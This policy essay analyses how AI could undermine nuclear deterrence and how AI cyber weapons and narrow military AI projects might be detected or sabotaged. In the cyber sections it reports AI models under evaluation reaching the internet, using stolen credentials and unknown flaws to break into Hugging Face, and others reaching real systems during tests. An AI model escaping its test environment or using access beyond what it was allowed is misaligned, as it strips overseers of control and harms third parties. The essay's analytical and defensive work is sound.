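A missile defense system has about half an hour to detect an attack and destroy possibly hundreds of missiles. AI could predict their paths more accurately and help tell real warheads from decoys. But the AI would have to learn from data about the rival's decoys, and the rival can disguise its decoys during missile tests.

The larger obstacle is the number of interceptors. Pimpale estimates that the United States has 44 that can be used against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If the United States fired four at every incoming missile, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one, assuming each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. It could then engage only 11 missiles, one fewer than a single Chinese missile submarine can carry, and its chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent.

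Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles shortly after launch, before they release their decoys, but most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile. A rival could also turn to other weapons, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing. A narrow AI project for missile defense would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate only as part of an enormous construction program, which rivals could watch grow.

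### Disabling command and control

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. AI could help it break into the networks that warn of an attack and carry orders to the forces. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) thinks that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected to its missiles, submarines and bombers. He adds that the attacker does not have to paralyze the system, because a delay might give other weapons enough time to destroy the victim's forces.

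Nuclear states protect these networks heavily, with bunkers as deep as 700 meters and backup systems that run different software. An attacker would probably need lasting access, and the risk of discovery would grow the longer it stayed. It could not test the attack on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. It could test on a simulated network instead, but the simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one.

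Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for retaliating if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and the hardest to assess, because outsiders know little about the systems' flaws or defenses.

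### Will deterrence hold?

The debate began before the recent advances in AI. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarizes a 2017 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the chance in 2017 at about 90 percent and concluded that an attacker could plausibly eliminate as many as 200 silos. If failures were independent, two warheads per silo would raise the chance to 99 percent, and an average of two of the 200 silos would survive.

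Lieber and Press were more cautious about mobile weapons, which they agreed were still very hard to find. But they thought hiding was becoming more difficult, and noted that at times during the Cold War the United States had trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that the article gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviet fleet was exposed for a while, but says the United States never came close to being able to carry out a splendid first strike.

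He and Lalwani argue mainly that an attacker must find nearly all of its targets at once, see through countermeasures it may never have encountered, and trust a plan it cannot test. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's list of where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and then risk the country on it. Suppose an attacker values disarming a rival at 50 and suffering retaliation at −1,000. It should attack only if its chance of complete success exceeds about 95 percent. With ten submarines to destroy, it would need about a 99.5 percent chance of destroying each one.

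The conclusion depends on how much damage the attacker will accept. Many scholars think that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports the view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation would still worry an attacker. American policy has long followed a different approach, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. If missile defenses reduced the cost of retaliation in the example from 1,000 to 200, the attacker would need only an 80 percent chance of complete success.

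Pimpale (2026) makes the main case against Winter-Levy and Lalwani in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in AI Frontiers in June. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering for military hardware and cut its cost by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford satellites that watch all the oceans, drones that follow submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his longer analysis, he estimates that the leading country could gain the ability to disarm a rival within two to five years of getting far enough ahead in AI. The attack would come in peacetime, when the rival had only a few submarines at sea.

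Pimpale's own figures suggest that this would be harder than he thinks. Research and administration account for about 50 to 70 percent of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which he also expects. He gives the example of a satellite instrument that can sell for over $100,000 although its materials may cost only a few thousand. His missile defense example requires an even larger reduction. In it, interceptors become cheaper than the missiles they stop because their price falls by a factor of 100, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and decoys cost much less than either.

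Pimpale thinks enough radar and laser satellites could expose submarines, while Sanchez concludes that these sensors would need advances far beyond what is plausible. Lower costs would not help if the satellites could not detect submarines. On whether they could, Sanchez's and Stefanick's technical work is better evidence than Pimpale's broader argument about costs.

Speed could matter more than cost or physics. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that deterrence could weaken if AI gave one country new capabilities faster than others could adapt, creating what they call windows of vulnerability. Pimpale's scenario of a country with a large AI lead is an example, but the danger there comes from the lead's breadth, which makes many large projects affordable at once. That gives a rival reason to worry about the leader's general AI program, but much less reason to attack a single laboratory that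 works on sonar.

### When doubt is enough

A state may act on its fears even if its forces are safe. New software for analyzing satellite images leaves little for foreign spies to see, so the states it threatens would have to guess how well it works. They may overestimate it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an early period of hype in which people often expect more of a technology than it can deliver. The attacker can't test its plan, which should reassure the defender, but the defender may stay afraid because it can't test the plan either.

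Press lists several ways a worried state might protect its arsenal. It could build more weapons, which might start an arms race. It could also raise its alert level and prepare to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. A state in a hurry to launch would have less time to catch such a mistake.

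A country whose nuclear forces are threatened could also disperse its weapons. Press explains that this protects them fully only if local commanders can launch without the national leadership, because an attacker could otherwise kill the leaders and leave the weapons useless. Giving more people that ability makes an unauthorized launch more likely. An added risk of one in 1,000 each year would come to about 2 percent over 20 years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a similar reaction to threats against command networks. According to *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), Fakti's summary of their essay, countries that fear such attacks may cut the number of steps needed to launch.

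Pimpale suggests that a country falling behind could also sabotage its rival by disrupting supplies, corrupting training data or interfering with training runs, but he thinks this would work only early on. He expects missile strikes on data centers or attacks on researchers to start wars. Under the attack rule from the previous section, the huge loss of being unable to retaliate favors attacking, but the huge harm that could follow from attacking a nuclear power weighs against it. A state can disperse its launchers or make its submarines quieter without finding the laboratory, and it can return the launchers to their garrisons if the alarm proves false.

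The Soviet Union was in this position when American submarines were trailing its own. It responded by moving its missile submarines into bastions and making them quieter. This is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union also had hundreds of missiles in silos and so could be patient.

These reactions also endanger the country that builds the submarine finder. If a rival responds by delegating launch authority, the builder may face a higher risk of nuclear war even if it never planned a first strike. Stefanick reports that David Logan, who studies China's nuclear forces, has suggested that the United States may need to limit its operations against Chinese missile submarines for this reason. A government that took this advice would restrain its own project without any threat from abroad.

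### Large and small arsenals

Russia and the United States are the hardest countries to disarm, because an attacker would have to eliminate several kinds of forces. If it had a 90 percent chance of eliminating each of three kinds, it would have a 73 percent chance of eliminating all three. Russia may be less secure over the long term, since it lacks a strong AI industry to develop countermeasures.

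A small arsenal leaves an attacker with fewer weapons to find and fewer missiles to intercept. Britain often has only one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying it would have a 90 percent chance of eliminating all the missile submarines Britain had outside port. But Pimpale notes that an attacker might have to disarm a country's allies at the same time, and Britain's NATO allies include the United States.

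North Korea and Pakistan have less protection of this kind, and Press thinks countries with few resources will find it especially hard to keep their command systems safe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that both may be more tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces. They also have reason to fear tools that track launchers, but little prospect of stopping an American AI program. North Korea has skilled hackers, but using them against such a program would risk provoking a country that might be able to destroy most of its arsenal. Weak states are more likely to disperse launchers and delegate authority than to attempt sabotage, because those responses are easier for them.

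China may have the strongest combination of motive and means. It has about 600 nuclear warheads, far fewer than the United States, and only six missile submarines in its main class. Its mobile launchers are what AI image analysis would look for. It also has the technical skill to interfere with an American project, but it could instead use that skill to develop its own advanced AI and improve its decoys and defenses as American tools improve. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that such countermeasures would probably prevent the United States from disarming China, even if the United States reached AGI first.

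## AI-driven cyber weapons as a target

A hacking tool could black out cities and close ports without exposing any missile submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues class such a tool as a "subnuclear" superweapon because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the damage could be severe. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some electrical transformers take years to replace, so an attack that destroyed them could cause a blackout that outlasts the conflict.

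A state may sabotage a rival's AI hacking project even if the project's danger does not justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that military cyber commands need little reason to prepare attacks on a rival's AI data centers, because such preparation is their job even when the stakes are low. They are writing about superintelligence, but their argument may also apply to hacking projects, since cyber commands already watch foreign hackers most closely. Whether the danger also justifies sabotage depends partly on what AI can do.

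### What frontier models could do by late 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's other range in 3 of 10. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the other range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs power plants.

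Zero Energy, a newer range, is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and left no deliberate way in (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, solved it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents this as a rapid advance since April.

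The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, but that matters less here because a government building a cyber weapon would not want those safeguards.

OpenAI calls its own threshold "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown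 flaws during testing and combined them.

Criminals and spies seem to be using AI for simpler work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited new weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). *Red Kraken*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a more sophisticated break-in. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation reached the internet and used stolen credentials and unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

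The range results do not compare the models with the best government hackers, so they do not show whether any model is superhuman at hacking. The low price may matter more, because it would let a government try far more targets than its human hackers could. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy.

### The Red Kraken exercise

A CSIS article describes a tabletop exercise on July 21, 2026, in which an AI agent played Beijing and Republican and Democratic members of two US House committees played Washington. The agent was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China had in effect quarantined Taiwan and wanted to slow the American military response.

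Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten kinds of target. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weak points, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first move, the Americans spread out their defenses. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, the agent attacked the ports again, along with the commercial logistics software and IT services that the military depends on. In the third move, it targeted undefended AI systems that forecast demand and route cargo. It corrupted the information the Americans used to make decisions instead of shutting the systems down.

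CSIS judged the agent's success mainly by how much time it could gain China. A few days might matter a great deal if troops and munitions had to leave port before Taiwan gave in. But closing a port for less than a week does not threaten American survival, so MAIM's survival argument would not justify attacking a Chinese laboratory to prevent the delay.

The token rule explains much of the result. If each side has 20 tokens and the Americans put two on every target, the agent needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win any four targets. An attacker that moves second and can concentrate its tokens will usually do well under this rule, with or without AI.

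The exercise is better evidence of how an AI agent might choose targets than of whether it could break into them. The estimate of three to five days comes from the game, not from measurements of real ports. CSIS recommends that future exercises vary the warning time and the risk of escalation. This exercise cannot show whether fear of retaliation would have deterred Beijing, or whether earlier sabotage would have helped, because the ten targets did not include an AI laboratory. CSIS's advice is defensive: reliable backups, manual procedures for when software fails, and better intelligence on how rivals are using AI.

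### Defending a laboratory with its own tool

Unlike a submarine finder, a hacking tool can help protect the laboratory that develops it by searching the lab's network for weaknesses before a saboteur finds them. In a similar two-week trial, AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model specialized in security work, which finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. The model resembles a narrow AI project, although its name suggests that OpenAI adapted it from a general model.

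The state with the best hacking tool may therefore be the hardest to sabotage through its networks. This is an inference, but it would change the calculation. In the earlier example, where a dangerous project would cause a loss of 100 and escalation a loss of 10, an attack made sense if the project was more than 20 percent likely to be dangerous. If the tool's defenses cut the chance of successful sabotage from 50 percent to 10 percent, the attack would break even only if the danger were certain. A worried state would do better to attack before the tool worked, but it would then have less evidence that the project was dangerous.

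MAIM relies on the trailing state to threaten the leader. But a state that leads in AI-driven cyber weapons is better at both sabotage and defense, so its threats are more believable than its rival's. The trailing state could still use insiders or missiles, at a higher risk of escalation.

The leader may not be so secure. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital, for example, can't let an AI system rewrite its software without checking that the equipment will keep working. An AI laboratory can tolerate more disruption, but the leading companies have not always controlled even their own tests. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means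 such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Patching instead of attacking

OpenAI said it was reporting the two flaws that Astra found to the people who maintain the affected software. Once the maintainers write a fix and users install it, every other hacking tool that relied on those flaws becomes less useful. That includes tools in laboratories that an attacker could not sabotage because no intelligence service has found them.

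AI has greatly sped up the repair of software flaws. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC head Richard Horne says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Horne still expects more attacks, because AI also lets attackers find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale.

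Infrastructure is the hardest place to install fixes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some systems go years or even decades without them because they have to run continuously, need old software to work with other equipment, or use products whose makers have gone out of business. Yet the NCSC warned in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. The agency expects attackers to use AI against old technology across critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI.

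Even incomplete patching could make a nationwide attack much harder. Suppose ten power companies each have 20 flaws, and a tool has an even chance of finding each flaw. It would almost certainly get into all ten. If every company fixed 18 flaws, the tool would still have a 75 percent chance of getting into any given company, but only about a 6 percent chance of getting into all ten. If they all used the same software and so had the same two flaws left, the chance of getting into all ten could be as high as 75 percent.

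Patching can also make a crisis more dangerous. A state that has found flaws in a rival's systems has a reason to exploit them soon if it expects the rival to patch them. In peacetime, it may prefer to look for new flaws instead.

### How long a lead lasts

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the closed models that companies keep on their own computers. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has not changed much since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three newer cyber ranges. These gaps are a rough guide to how long one country's lead might last, although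 governments may have better tools than companies release.

Sabotage can achieve less when a rival's lead over open models is short. Suppose a rival's tool, if dangerous, would cause losses of 5 a month, and an equally good open model will appear in six months. The rival can download that model even if its own project is destroyed, so sabotage can prevent at most 30 in losses. If an attack has an even chance of success and would cause losses of 10 through escalation, it is worthwhile only if the project is more than 67 percent likely to be dangerous. If no open model were coming and sabotage delayed the project by a full year, the threshold would be 33 percent.

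The best models keep improving too, so a rival with a six-month lead may keep it. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the Anthropic model completed AISI's hardest range, and by the time an open model does, leading companies will probably have something better. Open models also spread the danger, because criminals can download them and remove their safeguards.

The months before this happens are valuable to defenders. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, and OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers and then to defenders, while limiting access for others. A state could use the same months to repair its infrastructure without attacking anyone.

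### Does nuclear retaliation already deter the worst attacks?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the threat of nuclear retaliation deters the worst cyberattacks, citing warnings from American generals and the fact that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If they are right, a state has less reason to sabotage a rival's hacking tool.

The grid's survival is weak evidence that the nuclear threat worked, since rivals may have been unable to cause a national blackout or seen little to gain from one in peacetime. Suppose the grid had a 90 percent chance of escaping such an attack without any nuclear threat, and a 99 percent chance if the threat worked. Someone who began with even odds that the threat worked should now be only about 52 percent confident that it did.

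Russian hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, in 2015 and 2016. The attacks fit Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion, but the outages lasted only hours, and Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict.

Nuclear weapons do not prevent smaller attacks or preparations for larger ones. According to CSIS, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, gained lasting access to American communications, energy, transportation and water systems, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. Britain also has nuclear weapons, yet the head of its National Cyber Security Centre attributes 75 percent of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states.

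The threat does not have to be very believable to deter a catastrophic attack. Suppose an attacker sees a 50 percent chance of being identified and, if identified, a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation that would do it 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50 units, which would deter an attack worth 30 units to the attacker but not one worth 80. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace. If the chance of identification fell to 10 percent, the expected harm would be only 10 units. For a disruption like the one in the CSIS exercise, the chance of nuclear retaliation would already be close to zero.

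The case for preventive sabotage is fairly weak for a nuclear power. The threat of retaliation may deter an attack that would cripple the whole country, and smaller attacks rarely do enough harm to justify the risk of striking first. A tool that could reach nuclear command networks would be an exception. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a firm promise of protection from a nuclear-armed ally are also more exposed. Taiwan has good reason to fear a Chinese tool that could shut down its power and ports, but sabotaging the project could give Beijing a pretext for war.

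## Telling a dangerous narrow project from ordinary work

Taiwan would first have to find the Chinese project and then establish that it was more than routine security research. Any state that wants to deter or sabotage a narrow AI project faces the same problem. Armed forces run many laboratories that work on sonar, satellite images and network security, and very few are close to building something that threatens another country's survival.

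### What an outsider could see

Training a frontier general model is hard to hide. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on as many as 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together can draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, and the leading companies have built far larger sites since. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, needed very little hardware by comparison. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper on the system, reports that it was trained on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week and then for another four days. Each chip has two cores, so the 64 chips would have drawn perhaps 30 kilowatts, much less than a supermarket does.

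The US government once tried to allow for this difference. Under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the concern that people could misuse specialized tools like AlphaFold to design new pathogens. The order also commissioned a study of the biological risks from models trained on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

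Even the lower threshold would have missed AlphaFold 2. If all 64 chips had run at top speed for 11 days, they would have performed about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thirteenth of 10²³. But a threshold low enough to catch AlphaFold 2 would also catch too much ordinary work. One server with eight H100 chips, at 40 percent of its top speed, performs 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in about four weeks, and universities and companies own many thousands of such servers.

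AlphaFold is only a rough guide to the computing power needed to build an AI system that finds submarines, because processing years of sonar recordings might take far more. The table compares what an outsider might notice about three kinds of project. The entries for the two narrow tools are inferences from how engineers build such systems.

| Sign | Frontier general model | Submarine finder built from scratch | Hacking tool adapted from a general model |
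|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Tens of thousands of advanced chips or more | Possibly a few racks of servers | Little beyond what trained the general model |
| Buildings | Enormous data centers | An ordinary naval laboratory | An office |
| Electricity | Tens of megawatts or far more | Hard to separate from the laboratory's normal use | Hard to separate from the data center's normal use |
| Staff | Thousands, many of them publicly known | Sonar specialists who may already work for the navy | A small security team |
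| Purchases | Billions of dollars' worth of chips and power equipment | Sensors, data storage, survey equipment | Very few |
| Tests | Public releases and benchmarks | Trials at sea | Trials on private copies of networks |

The submarine finder is easiest to notice from the signs at the bottom of the table, because it has to work in the ocean. For the hacking tool, no row contains more than a trace of anything an outsider could look for.

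### Arnold's objection and the reply

In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers that under MAIM, states would have trouble observing a rival's progress even when the target is superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centers, but these are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can make up for missing hardware. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models.

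Arnold adds that progress may come at many laboratories at once, and in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Spying can also raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a rival's work can often steal it too. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

He worries about both false alarms and missed threats. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project and might start a conflict. Or the analysts might overlook a new way of designing models and do nothing until it was too late.

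Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute that risk to the race to superintelligence. A state that cannot see what its rival is doing might attack early even if no one had proposed MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to help by giving states a reason to accept checks, such as verifying where chips are and letting AI systems help inspect data centers. They also point out that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily move them underground.

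Such checks work much better for Meta's 16,000 chips than for AlphaFold's 64. A few dozen chips could go missing unnoticed in a country that has millions, or could stay where they are and do different work. Arnold's complaint about unreliable measures therefore applies more strongly to narrow projects. DeepSeek used less hardware than its competitors but still needed a large cluster, whereas a narrow project may need so little that an observer can learn nothing from its hardware.

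His worry about speed applies mainly to hacking tools, which could improve overnight when a company releases a better general model.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article *Dual Use Deception* explains part of the difference with two properties. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version is developed separately, how a state deploys it, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to military use.

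The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely a technology is used, the more an inspection reveals beyond what it was meant to check. A foreigner who inspects a drone factory for armed drones may learn how the country makes all its drones, while one who inspects a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

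If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need close inspections to detect cheating on a treaty, but those inspections reveal too much if the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships: states can rely on their own intelligence |
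| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept close inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons: the dead zone |

A technology can move from one cell to another, as rockets did. In 1964 an attempt to freeze the superpowers' missile forces failed, in large part because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

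In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. The Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was not a weapon, and they also feared that inspections of their satellites would expose military secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies and found that almost all of those in the dead zone lacked agreements. The pattern is suggestive, but only five of their cases fall in that zone, and they accept that politics and the balance of power also affect whether states agree.

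In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI as a whole in the dead zone. A military might convert a civilian AI system in hours by retraining it, while converting older technologies took months. They allow that AI developed for a niche military purpose may be an exception, so narrow tools are worth examining one by one.

A network intrusion tool is also hard to tell from ordinary work, because the skill that finds flaws to exploit also finds flaws to repair, and nearly every organization with computers needs flaws repaired. Software that picks out missile launchers in satellite images is almost as hard to distinguish, because companies use similar software to count trucks and ships. A missile defense system is easy to recognize by its interceptors and radars, but not by its AI.

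The submarine finder's software might be hard to tell apart from a program that marine biologists use to track fish. But it has few civilian uses, and inspecting it would reveal little about the rest of the economy, so it is somewhat closer to nuclear material than to cyber weapons. The comparison with nuclear material doesn't hold inside the navy, where sonar research is closely tied to other secrets, such as what the navy's sensors can detect and where they are.

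The theory is about treaties. Spying and sabotage do not require anyone's consent, so a rival's worries about what inspectors might learn do not prevent them. Spies do share inspectors' difficulty in telling uses apart, since stolen sonar software may not reveal whether its owners are looking for submarines or fish.

States could deliberately make the difference clearer. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a cartel-like group of leading states and companies require military AI to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or to carry a digital watermark. Such rules would help protect commercial data centers from attacks meant for military projects, but they would also show saboteurs what to target. A government that expected sabotage would therefore be reluctant to adopt them, and one that wanted to cheat would leave off the watermark.

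### Projects that disappear into a general model

Converting a general model into a dangerous narrow one can take so little time and computing power that rivals would have almost nothing to detect. The computing power needed to train a given model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of training data. A company might train a general model on 10 trillion words, using 10,000 chips for 60 days. A military cyber command might then train the finished model on another billion words about network intrusion. That is one ten-thousandth as much data, so the extra training would occupy ten chips for six days.

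Developers also improve models by having them practice a task repeatedly, and the command might need to do this too. Such practice can take far more computing power than training on a billion words, but it could run in the same data center as the company's ordinary work, and an outsider who measured the building's electricity use would see no change. If the general model was already good enough, the command could skip the training altogether.

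Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to deploy DeepSeek's language models. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a military unit can run one on its own servers without any visible dealings with the company.

Foreign governments can test a published model themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, and find out roughly how well it hacks. But they cannot learn from these tests whether a cyber command has adapted the model, or how much better the adapted version is. Every country with the model could adapt it, so the test results do little to help distinguish a dangerous state from a harmless one.

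This further undermines a red line against developing an AI hacker, because no event marks the beginning of the work. A state could draw its line at the general model instead, but it would then be threatening a commercial product with millions of users because of what a few of them might do with it.

### What military purchases reveal

Software is only part of a system for finding submarines. A navy has to buy much of the rest, including sensors and detailed data on how sound travels in each part of the sea, and military purchases leave records.

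Probasco and colleagues at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA published them openly to attract bids, especially from companies outside the traditional defense industry. In many of them, it sought help finding things under the sea. It wanted AI that would recognize underwater targets by their sound, or clean up acoustic data so that submarines were easier to detect and torpedoes homed in on them better. It also wanted 3D images of small underwater objects.

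The PLA also wanted data on normal ocean conditions. Probasco and colleagues found projects to measure background noise, map salinity and predict the temperature layers that bend sound. One request described a worldwide system for analyzing the underwater environment that would use satellite measurements of sea-surface height and temperature. These projects need so much data that the PLA issued separate requests for storage and computing power. An analyst who combined these requests could learn a good deal about which problems Chinese naval researchers were trying to solve.

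This dataset is the best public evidence that narrow military AI projects leave traces, but it is much less useful for picking a target. It contains no classified documents, so the most sensitive projects may be missing. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was trying out many ideas and expected some to fail. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, and they could not tell which requests led to anything that worked.

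They also ran into the dual-use problem. Tracking fish migrations is much like tracking underwater vehicles, and seabed maps are useful to both scientists and navies. They assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the customer. That assumption is reasonable for a study of Chinese military interests, but a government would need better grounds before attacking a laboratory.

The number of suppliers makes a dangerous project harder to identify. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports on an earlier CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded over the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, of which only 338 won more than one. An intelligence agency that concentrated on repeat winners would overlook nearly four-fifths of the organizations.

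Purchasing records can also become unavailable. The requests that CSET collected are no longer online. A government that expected foreigners to use its purchasing records to choose sabotage targets would have a strong reason to stop publishing them, although this would make it harder to reach new suppliers.

Hacking tools leave even less of a record. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that hunt intruders on a network, trace attacks to their source and test encryption. They could not always tell whether a request involved AI, and most of the systems would be useful for defense. Trials at sea, by contrast, are hard to explain as ordinary work. If a navy keeps sending ships and drones to where a rival's missile submarines patrol, the rival has evidence that the navy is trying to track them, which it could not get from tenders.

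### Why most alarms would be false

Clues like these are never certain, and when dangerous projects are rare, even a fairly good intelligence service will mostly flag harmless ones. Take an invented case in which a rival has 200 programs that might be building a dangerous narrow tool, and 2 of them really are. The intelligence service flags 80 percent of dangerous programs and, by mistake, 10 percent of harmless ones. On average the results would be:

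| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Harmless | 19.8 | 178.2 | 198 |
| Total | 21.4 | 178.6 | 200 |

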